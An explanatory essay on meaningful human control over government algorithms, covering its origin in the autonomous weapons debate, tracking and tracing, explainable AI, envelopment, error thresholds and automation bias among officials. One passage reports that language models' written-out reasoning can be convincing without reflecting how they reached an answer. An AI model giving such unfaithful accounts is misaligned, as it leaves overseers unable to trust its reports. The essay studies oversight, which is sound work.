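# Meaningful human control over government algorithms, and citizens' control over the state that uses them

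## What is meaningful human control, and whose control is meant?

People have meaningful human control over a machine or computer system when they have enough control to steer what it does and to make someone answerable for it. Campaigners coined the phrase for a debate about weapons. People now also apply it to cars, hospital equipment and the algorithms that governments use to pay benefits, detect fraud, help judges sentence offenders and watch for terrorists. Hardly anyone disputes that humans should keep control of such systems, but it is harder to decide which humans, and many who call for human control never raise that question.

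### Algorithms in government

An algorithm is a series of steps that turns an input into an output. In a rule-based algorithm, people have written all the steps. For example, a child benefit office may run a program that counts the children in a household, compares the parents' income with a limit and works out the monthly payment. Even if the program is long, a patient reader could find the lines that determined any given payment.

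A machine-learning model is built from examples. A tax office might collect thousands of old tax returns that its inspectors have already marked as honest or fraudulent, and train a model by adjusting it until its outputs fit those cases. The model then gives each new return a score for the risk of fraud, though nobody at the tax office has written down what a suspicious return looks like. In *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy at Delft University of Technology, Robbins (2021) argues that the need for human control is pressing because such systems produce outputs without rules that humans gave them. Robbins grants that a rule-based program can also blur responsibility once it becomes complex enough.

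Either kind of algorithm can make automated decisions or support human ones. An automated decision takes effect without a human deciding the case, as when a roadside camera reads a number plate and a computer posts the speeding fine without any police officer looking at the picture. With decision support, a human uses the output but makes the decision, as when a parole board reads a computed score of a prisoner's risk of reoffending and then makes up its own mind. The benefit program may well pay out by itself, while the tax model may only move a return to the top of an inspector's pile. A crude rule that nobody checks can stop a family's rent money just as a machine-learning model can, though public worry tends to focus on machine learning.

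### A phrase from the weapons debate

Article 36 (2016), a British non-profit group that campaigns on weapons, wrote that it had coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks", and UNIDIR, the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, also credits the group. An early use is in *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (Article 36, 2013), a memorandum for diplomats who met in Geneva in November 2013 under a treaty on conventional weapons. In it, the group asked the diplomats to work out what such control would involve and suggested that they start from weapons their armies already had.

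One of these was the sensor-fused munition. A commander fires it over a chosen area, where its sensors search for a target feature, such as the heat of an armoured vehicle's engine, and it strikes the first object that matches. That object could be a tractor, a lorry or a school bus, since their engines are warm too. The commander has no say in what the weapon hits after the launch, so whatever control the commander has lies in choices that people make beforehand: what counts as a target, how large the area is and how long the weapon may search.

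The 2016 paper, for another meeting in Geneva, bases the demand for control on two premises. The first is that people broadly find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever. The second is that a person who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer gives the cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", has no substantive control. Some human control is therefore required, and it must be substantive; "meaningful" marks that threshold. When critics called the word vague, Article 36 replied that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states said what they required. Its own proposal had four elements: technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent; accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the setting; timely human judgement and a chance to intervene; and a framework of accountability.

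The original formula called for meaningful human control "over individual attacks", words that later users of the phrase often drop. They specified that humans had to control each single attack, and more or less specified that this meant the humans who planned or ordered it. The laws of war address human beings, and they require the people who plan or decide on an attack to judge it in its circumstances. Article 36 feared that autonomous weapons would stretch the notion of an attack until one approval covered a wide area and a long time. A general might then approve a large operation as lawful on the whole although it contained many unlawful strikes.

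Campaigners and some governments soon adopted the phrase. Denmark, for instance, declared that all use of force must remain under meaningful human control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) observed that policy-makers and engineers lacked a detailed theory of what the principle required, and proposed one based on two conditions, tracking and tracing. Roughly, tracking means that a system responds to the relevant human reasons, and tracing means that its results lead back to a person who understood it. The theory is also meant to cover civilian machines, especially self-driving cars. One of the paper's opening examples is a driver who died in 2016 when a car in autonomous mode mistook a white truck for part of the sky.

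A doctor who signs off a computer's reading of an X-ray with no means of checking it is in much the same position as the soldier at the fire button. So is an intelligence analyst who puts a traveller on a no-fly list by confirming an algorithm's label of "terrorist", the kind of case Robbins brought into the discussion. But a border agency or a tax office has no commander who orders each action and answers for it. When people began to apply the phrase "meaningful human control" to public administration, they no longer had its original answer to who should be in control.

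### The loop and the responsibility gap

People often describe the human's role by its position relative to the "loop", the process that runs from input to result. Robbins distinguishes three positions. With a human in the loop, no output takes effect until a person has approved it. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can step in, but the output takes effect if the person does nothing. With humans out of the loop, nobody can step in once the system is running. Robbins illustrates the last position with a drone programmed to recognise Osama bin Laden's face. Once activated, it would find, follow and kill whomever it matched to that face.

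A benefits office that uses a fraud model could require a caseworker to confirm each suspicion before a payment stops, let payments stop after two days unless a supervisor cancels the order, or let them stop at once. Only the first arrangement is decision support. The other two produce automated decisions, even though a supervisor can intervene in the second.

These terms describe a position, and a person can hold that position without having control. Officials are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. A person may also, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note, be present and able to influence one part of a system but unable to influence the parts that matter more morally.

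Where control is missing, it is hard to say who is to blame. Suppose a tax model wrongly scores a shopkeeper as a likely fraudster, the tax office freezes her account, and her business fails. The inspector followed a score he could not examine, the engineers never wrote a rule about shopkeepers, and the head of the office had bought a product with a good record. Each can honestly say that the mistake was not theirs. This is the responsibility gap, a term that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven trace to a 2004 work by Andreas Matthias.

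A legislature could formally close the gap by naming someone who must always take the blame, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain that this works only up to a point. Some kinds of legal liability require only a fairly simple causal link between a person and the harm, so an office could be made to pay compensation. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A court will struggle to convict an inspector who had none of these, and it would be unfair to try. Robbins calls it disingenuous to put moral and legal responsibility on people in or on the loop whose control was never meaningful.

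### The chain from voters to the algorithm

In a parliamentary democracy, voters elect a parliament, which passes laws, approves spending and holds a minister to account. The minister directs the authority that uses the algorithm, such as the tax office, a police force or an intelligence agency. The authority gives its officials their tasks and tools, and the algorithm does part of the work. At each step, people delegate work and try to control how it is done. "Human control" can refer to control at any of these steps, not only to the official's control over the algorithm.

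Some numbers that Robbins uses to explain how to measure an algorithm's success also help show what this means. A thousand people buy plane tickets to some destination, and 20 of them are terrorists. An algorithm that clears everybody is right about 980 people, so it is 98% accurate but useless. Another algorithm flags ten passengers, nine of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 90%. Its recall, the share of the terrorists that it finds, is only 45%, or nine out of 20. Engineers can generally raise recall only by lowering precision, which means flagging more innocent people.

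Different people control different parts of this system. Suppose an official at the gate reviews the ten flags. She is the human in the loop, and if she is good at her job she will clear the one innocent passenger. She can't stop the eleven terrorists who board unflagged, because she reviews only the passengers the system flags. Nor does she control the balance between missing terrorists and stopping innocent travellers. Someone in the authority set that balance when choosing the system's settings, possibly without thinking of it as policy. The minister decides whether the agency should screen passengers in this way, and parliament decides whether it may use their booking records. Voters can reward or punish all of these people, but only if they have heard of the programme. A government spokesman could therefore say truthfully that a human controls the system while meaning only the official's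 power over the ten flagged passengers.

Control at one link in the chain does not guarantee control at the next. A minister may control an agency whose staff do not understand their own model, or an agency may have mastered its model but told parliament nothing about it. Most real arrangements are also more complicated than this chain, since private firms build many of the models, and courts and auditors provide oversight from outside it. Some of the people the algorithm is used to assess have no place in the chain. A foreign passenger on that flight, for example, has no vote in the country that screens her.

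### Robbins's double requirement

Most writing on meaningful human control (MHC) concerns how designers and officials deal with the machine. Robbins also considers citizens' control over the state. Robbins argues that the methods a state uses against terrorism need legitimacy, and that legitimacy comes from citizens, so they must consent to some degree before the state uses AI for this purpose. The state must therefore have MHC over its algorithms, and citizens, in Robbins's words, "must be assured that they have MHC" over the conduct of the state itself. Together, these two demands can be called the double requirement.

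Meaningful human control over government algorithms requires three things. First, the state must control the algorithm. Second, citizens must control the state, directly or through people who act for them (public control). Third, citizens must have good grounds to know that they have this control (assurance).

Each can exist without the others. Take an intelligence agency that uses a model to draw up a no-fly list. Its analysts may know the model thoroughly and correct its errors every day, while nobody outside the agency has ever agreed to the list. The state then controls the algorithm without the public controlling the state. Or suppose that a parliamentary committee, meeting in secret, holds the agency strictly to what voters have authorised. Citizens then have public control through the committee, but they have no assurance, because they cannot tell from outside whether the committee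 is doing its job. A minister might also persuade the public that the agency is under control when it is not, but the public's confidence would not be assurance because it would rest on bad grounds.

The two demands also differ in what has to be controlled. The state has to control algorithms, while citizens have to control what the state does, including its choice to use an algorithm, the data that go into it, and plenty of conduct that involves no computer. On this reading, voters need no say over a model's settings as long as they control the people who choose those settings. It is unclear whether "control" can mean the same thing in both cases, because a state consists of people with their own views and interests, and nobody can configure it as an engineer configures a model.

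Robbins makes the claim about counter-terrorism, where agencies work in secret and someone wrongly labelled can lose their liberty, but the reasoning applies more widely. If the state needs its citizens' consent because it acts for them, it also needs that consent when it collects taxes and pays benefits. The demand may be easier to meet there, since secrecy is a smaller obstacle.

### The statements of November 2026

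In November 2026, the leaders of three governments endorsed human control of AI within two weeks of one another, but none made clear which humans they meant.

When President Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen on November 19, he said that the two countries should guard against the risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which the Chinese government published on its website. Control by an official, a general, the party leadership or the public would satisfy that wording, so it does not require public control.

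Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the American account on CNBC the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for the technology. Involvement is a weaker condition than control, since even a soldier who presses the button on a computer's cue is involved. Bessent's wording also has the machine making the decision. He spoke of "major" military actions as well, without saying which actions count as major. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Detailed rules could settle the matter,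 but Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, went into more detail on November 30 before the Liaison Committee, the House of Commons committee that questions prime ministers. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the official summary from the Prime Minister's Office, gives the core principle as "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Burnham's chief worry was that AI might soon build more capable AI with little or no human involvement. The word "humans" is precise enough for that danger, where the contrast is with machines, but not for a government's use of AI on its citizens, because both officials and citizens are human.

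Burnham proposed four international guardrails, and the first is that "AI does what we want, and we can tell when it is going wrong". Its meaning depends on who "we" are. In the transcript that Byrne (2026) posted the same day in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham defined "we" once, as "Governments and the public", but only under the second guardrail, which is about who should hear of the risks. The transcript contains no such definition for control. The Prime Minister's Office also quotes Burnham as saying that "elected governments serving the public" must shape the future of AI, which at least places control with people whom voters can remove. Under this scheme, the public receives information about the risks and can be confident that AI is a force for good. Burnham told the committee that there has to be "control at every level", but did not say what the levels were.

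## What puts an algorithm under control?

Checking whether a government controls its algorithms requires knowing what control is. The most influential philosophical answer is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory, which sets two conditions, tracking and tracing. They adapted it from a theory about people, which explains much of what it requires of a tax office or a police force.

### From free will to machines

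In 1998 the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed that people are responsible for an action when they have "guidance control" over it. The idea belongs to a tradition called compatibilism, which holds that people can be responsible for what they do even if everything they do has ordinary causes. Fischer and Ravizza therefore look at the process that leads to an action, and they set two conditions. First, the process has to respond to reasons, meaning that in a good range of circumstances the person would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. An agoraphobic fails this test if he sees someone in trouble on the street and knows he ought to help, but can't make himself go out. Second, the process has to be the person's own. A brainwashed person may respond flexibly to reasons, but somebody else put the process there. Someone who settles an important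 matter by tossing a coin, on the other hand, chose that method knowingly and so is still responsible for the result.

This kind of control does not require a human power that escapes causes, so people do not automatically lose it when they hand part of a decision to a machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process by which people act, and they apply both tests to the whole process. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) explains that the "system" in this theory includes the technology's social and legal surroundings. In a benefit office, it would include the fraud model, the caseworkers, the forms and the rules for appeals. The system can therefore still respond to an important fact that the model misses, provided that a caseworker reliably finds it in time.

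### Tracking

Under the tracking condition, a system must "demonstrably and verifiably" respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took the term "tracking" from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick held that a belief is knowledge only if it tracks the facts, meaning that the believer would have thought otherwise if the facts had been different. In their example, a tennis fan leaves the room during a Wimbledon final, comes back to see Federer serving for the match, and switches off, sure that Federer has won. Federer does win, but rain had interrupted play and the BBC was showing the previous year's final. The fan's belief is true, but it isn't knowledge, because he would have held it even if Federer had lost.

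Suppose that the fact in question is whether a mother who claims child benefit has income that she did not declare. A fraud model tracks this fact if two things hold:

- if she had undeclared income, the model would flag her claim;
- if she had none, the model would not flag it.

Both statements concern what would happen in different circumstances, so a good record on past cases does not establish them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well on new pictures, but it was responding to the snow behind the animals. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A fraud model could similarly treat handwriting as a sign of fraud if inspectors in earlier years happened to investigate mostly handwritten forms. No model passes the test every time, and the theory allows for a threshold of sufficient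 reliability, which someone has to set for each purpose.

The system must also respond to what the facts mean to the people behind it. Robbins gives the example of someone who regularly downloads *Inspire*, a jihadist magazine, and searches for how terrorists evade surveillance. An algorithm labels this person a terrorist, and a human analyst with the same records might well agree. But if the analyst learned that the person was writing a doctoral thesis on counter-terrorism, she would change her mind, so the algorithm should change its output too.

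It could fail to do so in several ways. If the agency gives it only download and search records, the thesis cannot affect the output, because reading for a thesis and reading to prepare an attack leave much the same records. If it also receives employment data, but its training examples included no researchers, it could not have learned that the thesis matters. If the engineers then adjust it to clear anyone with a university account, it will also clear a plotter who has enrolled in chemistry.

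An agency might instead meet the condition outside the algorithm, by having an analyst find out what the person does for a living before the label has any effect. That works only if the analyst actually checks, which automation bias makes doubtful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also allow changing the system's surroundings. A self-driving car that copes badly with cyclists may be under control on a road without any. Similarly, an intelligence agency could leave university libraries out of its searches, but it would then miss anyone who plots in one.

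### Whose reasons should a state's system track?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say the reasons that count may be those of the operator, the designers, the legislators or other policy-makers, depending on the case. They also accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war because she wants the military advantage, she has control because the weapon is doing what she wants, and she is to blame.

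The people whose reasons a benefit office's algorithm could be expected to track want different things. The caseworker wants a shorter queue, the director has a savings target, and the minister hopes to look tough before an election. Parliament passed the benefit law so that parents who qualify would get the money. A model that flags expensive claims on thin evidence helps the director meet the savings target but undermines the purpose of the law.

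Under the theory, a self-driving car should always obey the traffic rules that society sets through its public authorities, and sometimes unwritten conventions, but possibly not one driver's peculiar reading of them. By analogy, an official's reasons would count only if they fit the purposes of the law. Kozlovski describes an ordering of reasons that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later proposed. "Proximal" reasons lie close to the act, such as a driver's wish to take the wheel. "Distal" reasons lie further back, such as the aim of driving safely. The system follows a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one, so the car lets its driver steer until she fails to brake for an obstacle, and then takes over. In the office, the aim of paying people what the state owes them would override the wish to close a file today. The ordering helps only once people have agreed on the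 distal reasons, though, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio grant that reasonable people may disagree about which of these a system should track.

The word "reason" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is the consideration for which somebody acts, while a normative reason is one that really counts in favour of acting. According to Kozlovski, Veluwenkamp argued in 2022 that tracking must concern normative reasons. Guidance control supports this reading. A drug addict has motivating reasons to take the drug, since she wants it and believes it will bring relief, but she lacks control because she cannot respond to the normative reasons for stopping.

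An inspector may believe that families who move house often are usually cheating. If she is wrong, a model that copies her decisions will reflect her motives but not what her job requires. Engineers who interview officials, or train a model on their past decisions, collect motivating reasons, which are the considerations officials act on. Veluwenkamp's view would also require the engineers to find out which considerations actually justify an investigation.

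This change would make it harder to tell who is in control. A child's going hungry is a reason for anyone to keep paying benefits, whether caseworker, engineer or minister. If the reasons a system tracks belong to everybody in this way, tracking them does not show which person is in control, and we have to rely on tracing alone. Kozlovski adds that ignoring people's actual aims can also be wrong. It is at least unclear whether a self-driving car should refuse to take a gambling addict to the casino because he means to lose his child's college fund there. A benefit system should likewise pay a parent who will spend the money foolishly. An official has a weaker claim to such deference, because the official is deciding about other people's lives.

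### When reasons do not settle one answer

Kozlovski's own argument concerns a further problem that both readings of "reason" leave open. The tracking condition seems to assume that the relevant reasons, once weighed, favour one option, but often they do not. The philosopher Joseph Raz described a person who must choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, yet the two are not so exactly equal in value that the person might just as well toss a coin. Kozlovski calls this "reasons underdetermination". More data or computing power would not resolve it, because there is no best answer to find.

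Public authorities face such cases all the time. Suppose a council has one vacant flat and two families who need it. One has a disabled child, and the other has spent eight years in a single damp room. A program that scores them at 71.3 and 70.9 adds disability to waiting time using a made-up unit, and the apparent precision of the scores hides this. Kozlovski gives the example of an officer who must decide how to deal with mutinous soldiers. Programmers could assign a weight to every aspect of the case and calculate the ideal response, but doing so would be absurd.

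An authority could have the system abstain in such cases and pass them to an official, though Kozlovski notes that this would make the system much less useful if the cases are common. The authority could also choose one reasonable reading of a vague criterion, such as that "need" means medical need first. Or it could follow the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that people faced with such options can create a reason to choose one by committing to it. Chang has individuals in mind, but a council does something similar when it votes to house disabled children first. An engineer who sets a weight in a settings file makes the same kind of choice, but without anyone's authority.

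Underdetermination affects only some of a benefit office's work. There is a right answer to whether a claimant earned undeclared money last March, even if nobody knows it. The problem arises when the office decides which of two doubtful claims to check first, or how harshly to treat an honest mistake.

### Tracing

The tracing condition developed from Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the process be the person's own. Its name comes from cases like a drunk driver who may be incapable of control when he crashes but is responsible because he chose to drink before driving. If someone had secretly drugged his tea, responsibility would be traced to whoever drugged it. With a machine, responsibility can be traced back through designers, inspectors and managers.

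Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that a system's actions be traceable to at least one person who understands both what the system can do, including its possible effects, and that others may rightly blame them for those effects. It is not enough for two people to have half of this understanding each. In one of the paper's cases, programmers know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. This leaves a responsibility gap even though nobody has acted in bad faith. The same gap could arise in a benefit office if a software firm's engineers know that their fraud model does badly with irregular earnings, while the office's director, who answers for the results, believes that it works equally well for everyone.

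Tracing therefore requires people who are able and willing to prevent harm, not just someone to blame afterwards. On this account, a pilot has a duty to check beforehand whether the cockpit systems will allow the right action in an emergency, and the designers have a duty to make that check possible. A director who buys a model under a contract that forbids testing has failed before any harm occurs, much as the driver did when he started drinking.

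Kozlovski observes that the theory is deliberately vague about how much the responsible person must understand, so that it can fit different settings. Robbins does not think the person has to know how the machine arrived at a particular output. A case that Kozlovski takes from Baum and colleagues suggests that this may require too little understanding. Herbert, a personnel manager, rejects an applicant named April because a computer system recommends it. The system is officially accredited and Herbert has good grounds to trust it, but it is biased against Black women. Herbert knows he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her. It would be unfair to blame him directly for the discrimination, and he can't explain it to her. Governments buy such decision support too, including the Dutch state, whose system for detecting fraud in childcare benefits Kozlovski mentions. Baum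 and colleagues conclude that these systems should give reasons for their recommendations, as human experts would.

### The case against relying on explanations

Robbins divides proposals for meaningful human control into two groups. Human-centred proposals give a person a role, such as approving each output. Technology-centred proposals place requirements on the algorithm, and Robbins includes explainable AI, machine ethics, and tracking and tracing in this group. Tracing fits the group poorly, since an authority can fail that condition simply by not training its director. Machine ethics is the attempt to build moral reasoning into machines so that nobody needs to step in. Robbins regards it as giving up on control, because it hands machines the most meaningful decisions.

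Explainable AI seems more promising. Had Herbert's system shown him that April's ethnicity lowered her score, he could have overruled it. A person who knows the considerations behind an output can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule it, and Robbins thinks the many published principles that call for explanations are meant to make this possible. For that purpose, an explanation must give reasons. Learning only that a convict's data resemble those of past reoffenders doesn't help a judge evaluate the high-risk label, because the same is true of everyone the model labels high-risk. The explanation must also reach the person who uses the algorithm. The convict may need one too, to contest the label, but that serves a different purpose.

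Robbins argues that whether a decision needs an explanation depends on what is being decided, whoever or whatever decides it. Putting someone on a terrorist watch list requires a justification even when a human analyst does it, and a good track record does not provide one. A sniper who shoots a child cannot justify the shot by citing her record of never having hit a civilian. Some outputs need no explanation. Programs that sort photographs of moles into harmless and malignant have outperformed dermatologists, and a "malignant" label leads to a biopsy, which independently shows whether the program was right.

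Robbins sees a catch-22 in using machine learning for decisions that do need explaining. Suppose an algorithm produces an explanation for each name on a watch list. One explanation is that the person is Muslim, lives in a poor neighbourhood and likes *The Godfather*, and an analyst should reject it. Another is that the person often uses the word "jihad" in online forums, has downloaded issues of *Inspire* and communicates over Telegram, an encrypted messaging service. Robbins thinks these considerations together may justify the listing. But the analyst can tell which explanation is acceptable only if she already knows which considerations are acceptable. In that case, programmers can write those considerations into an ordinary rule-based program, which anyone can read, and the agency doesn't need machine learning.

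This argument wrongly assumes that anyone who can recognise good reasons can also list them. An analyst can see that a taste in films is irrelevant without having a full account of what is relevant, how much each thing counts and how they combine. In Robbins's own example, the explanation that is supposed to be acceptable fits the doctoral student very well, so a program with those three considerations written into it could put her on the list. The analyst knows that a further fact can defeat all three, which the programmers left out. Kozlovski suggests that for the purpose of blame it may be enough if an explanation rules out clearly bad reasons. An agency that used explanations to filter out such reasons would still have a use for machine learning.

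Explanations could also help people audit a model. If an engineer can see which parts of a picture led the program to answer "wolf", they can spot that it is relying on the snow. An auditor who collected the explanations for 5,000 flagged benefit claims might notice that many of them cited handwriting, and have the office retrain the model. Robbins accepts that explanations can teach people things, such as that a material not on any list is useful for making bombs, but holds that this knowledge gives no one control over the decision at hand. That is true of a single decision, but a benefit office runs its model for years, and finding and removing a bad pattern gives it more control over later decisions.

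A more serious problem is that explanations may be untrue. Kozlovski points out that some methods use a second model to interpret the first, and that the result may be no more than a plausible story. Language models that write out their reasoning pose the same risk. Barez and colleagues warned in 2025 that such reasoning can be convincing without reflecting how the model reached its answer. Where hundreds of variables each contribute a little, naming three of them may mislead. And where the reasons don't favor one option over another, even an accurate explanation may not be enough. A doctor who learns that the system chose patient A for a transplant because of A's age still can't tell patient B why B must wait. Auditors can get around some of these problems by testing a suspicion directly. For example, they can enter the handwritten claims as typed ones and see whether the scores change.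 A caseworker handling a single file usually has to rely on the explanation she is given.

### Envelopment

Robbins wants people to ask first whether a machine should do the task at all. Nobody, for example, installs cameras in children's bedrooms and then drafts rules to protect the children's privacy. For tasks that a machine may be given, Robbins proposes envelopment. In robotics, the envelope is the space that a robot can reach. The philosopher Luciano Floridi used dishwashers to show why it matters. A humanoid robot at the sink might scrub a non-stick pan with a wire brush or mistake a tablet computer for a plate, whereas a simple machine in a closed box washes dishes very well. Floridi was explaining when robots succeed, but Robbins uses the idea to test when it is acceptable to use them.

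To draw an envelope, people need to know five things about a system: its training data, its inputs, its possible outputs, its function and the boundaries within which it should work. A scanner that looks for weapons in luggage does well on this test. Its training data are pictures of bags with weapons in them, its inputs are X-ray images, and its possible outputs are "weapon" and "no weapon". Nobody knows exactly how it classifies a given bag, and Robbins thinks nobody needs to. Tight limits on one of the five items can make up for ignorance about the others. A machine that blows up roadside bombs may be acceptable even if its makers have disclosed almost nothing about it, as long as soldiers use it only where nobody could be hurt.

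A benefit office could draw an envelope for its fraud model along these lines:

| Item | What the office establishes | A limit it could set |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which past claims the model learned from, and why inspectors had picked them | No use on groups that the data barely cover, such as the self-employed |
| Inputs | Declared income, payroll records, household size | No nationality, no social media posts |
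| Outputs | The probability that a check would find undeclared income | No output that stops a payment |
| Function | Choosing claims for a check | No use by the police or the immigration service |
| Boundaries | Child benefit under the present law | No use after a change in the law until staff have tested the model again |

Robbins concludes that an authority should not use a system if it can't find out enough to fill in such a table, or can't work within the limits that follow. Filling in the table is not enough, because someone also has to enforce the limits. An envelope can itself be objectionable, because people may have to adapt their lives to suit the machine. A parent with three casual jobs, for example, might have to fit her earnings into a form designed for one employer.

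Wood (2025) argues similarly that limits set in advance on a weapon's operations and targets can preserve clear lines of responsibility and control, even when no human supervises the weapon as it selects and engages targets. Robbins is more doubtful that anyone can set safe limits around an autonomous weapon. In a benefit office, both arguments would place much of the control in decisions people make before the first claim arrives.

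But a model can stay inside its envelope and still wrongly flag a family. The limits in the table reduce the harm a mistake can do without showing which flags are mistakes. At the airport, a guard can check a flagged bag by opening it. Robbins also sees no need for explanations when a bank's model blocks a credit card, since the customer only has to confirm the purchase. A mother suspected of benefit fraud can't clear herself that easily. The benefits office needs a check that is quick, independent of the score and harmless to honest claimants. It also needs to compare results across groups, because explaining a single decision doesn't show whether a model works worse for some of them. The programs that classify moles, for example, do worse on dark skin.

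### Value judgements and the choice of threshold

Robbins ends by suggesting that the outputs which need an explanation are value judgements with morally significant consequences, and that machines should not produce them. If nobody can inspect the considerations a machine works from, it should not be used to judge how the world morally ought to be. For the fraud model, this rules out "this parent deserves a fine" and probably "this claim is suspicious". It allows "a check would find undeclared income", a prediction that a caseworker can prove right or wrong. But predictions and value judgements are not always easy to separate. If inspectors in the past marked honest mistakes as fraud, a model trained on their files will repeat their judgement as a prediction. Someone also has to decide how high a score must be before the office acts, and that decision involves a value judgement too.

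Robbins's example of a thousand airline passengers, 20 of whom are terrorists, illustrates what that decision involves. The first two rows below come from Robbins, and the third is a hypothetical case in which engineers have lowered the threshold so that the algorithm flags more people.

| Setting | Passengers flagged | Terrorists found | Innocent people flagged | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
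| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | none to measure | 0% | 98% |
| High threshold | 10 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 45% | 98.8% |
| Low threshold | 60 | 18 | 42 | 30% | 90% | 95.6% |

The low threshold finds twice as many terrorists as the high one but is less accurate than an algorithm that flags no one. Lowering the threshold increases the number of flags from ten to 60, which catches nine more terrorists and stops 41 more innocent people. We cannot determine from the data whether catching those terrorists justifies stopping those innocent people.

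Anyone who picks a threshold for stopping people has assumed how bad one kind of error is relative to the other. Let M be the harm of missing a guilty person, S the harm of stopping an innocent one, and p the probability that a given person is guilty. Stopping that person has an expected harm of (1 − p) × S, and letting them go has an expected harm of p × M, so stopping does less expected harm when p is greater than S / (S + M). If missing a terrorist is nine times as bad as stopping an innocent traveller, the threshold is 10%. An engineer who simply aims for the highest accuracy has assumed that the two errors are equally bad, which puts the threshold at 50%.

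In a benefit office, by contrast, a false alarm may do more harm than a missed case. A missed overpayment costs the state money, which it may recover later, but a family whose payment is wrongly stopped may lose its home. If stopping an honest claimant's money is four times as bad as missing a false claim, the office should stop a payment only when the probability of fraud is above 80%. A much lower probability would justify a letter asking for a payslip. These thresholds depend on the scores being sound estimates of probability. Robbins warns that in counter-terrorism they may not be, because there are few past cases to learn from and terrorists change their methods to avoid detection.

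Setting M and S is a value judgement, so on Robbins's view it cannot be left to the machine. Like the official at the airport gate, the caseworker can't make it either. If the office keeps the supplier's default setting, the supplier makes the judgement for everybody, perhaps without knowing that a family's rent depends on the payment. To meet the tracing condition, the office needs one particular person to choose the threshold for each kind of action, who understands how many honest families it will affect and expects to answer to them.

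## Can an official who reviews an algorithm's outputs control it?

In February 2020 Eyal Weizman was due to fly to Miami to open an exhibition by Forensic Architecture, the London research agency he directs, which investigates human rights violations. Two days before the flight, the US embassy emailed him that he had lost his visa waiver. The email gave no reason and no opportunity to appeal, so he went to the embassy to apply for a visa. In *The algorithm is watching you*, Weizman recounts that the officer who interviewed him attributed the decision to an "algorithm" that had identified a security threat. The officer did not know what had triggered it. He suggested it could be something Weizman was involved in, people he knew, places he had visited, hotels he had stayed at, or a pattern among these. The officer asked for 15 years of travel history, including who had paid for the trips. He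 added that Homeland Security investigators could work faster if Weizman named the people in his network who might have triggered the algorithm, which Weizman declined to do.

This process included an officer who had time to talk to the suspect, but he could not judge whether the flag was a mistake because he did not know the reason for it. He also became involved after the decision had taken effect, and investigators elsewhere were to assess the case. We have only Weizman's account of the interview, and the officer may have known the reason but had orders not to reveal it. If the account is right, the only check left was for the suspect to supply evidence about himself and his contacts. An authority's promise that a human will review an algorithm's outputs is worth little unless the reviewer can tell a wrong output from a right one.

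### Why reviewers miss mistakes

If a computer scientist had seen only the flag, she would have done no better than the embassy officer, even with a week to review it. Other reviewers could find the information they need but don't have the time. A caseworker who must clear 80 flagged claims in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has less than six minutes for each, which may be enough to open the file but not to phone an employer.

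Even people with time and information tend to rely on the machine. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of error that result from automation bias. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, like a caseworker who approves an obviously false claim because its score is low. In a commission error, a person acts on a false alarm despite evidence against it, like a caseworker who stops a mother's payment although her payslips are in the file. Much of the early research concerned pilots, who came to rely on automated cues instead of looking for information themselves. Complex tasks and time pressure make the bias worse, while people who have to answer to others for their decisions are less prone to it.

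Training helps only somewhat. Green (2022) reports in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the system's outputs.

People can also err in the opposite direction, by ignoring an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than they are. This tendency is called algorithm aversion. An authority that only tells its staff to be more sceptical may therefore replace one kind of error with another. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have found automation bias mostly in diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, and algorithm aversion mostly in forecasting. Governments use algorithms for both. A caseworker can look for evidence that a claimant hid income, but a parole board can't check in the same way whether a prisoner will reoffend.

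Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. Green draws here on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "ironies of automation" in 1983. An authority usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes. Judging a prediction can be harder than making one, and people who no longer make predictions get out of practice. A tax inspector who once read 2,000 returns a year in full may sense that a flagged return is ordinary, but a successor who has read only flagged returns has little to compare it with.

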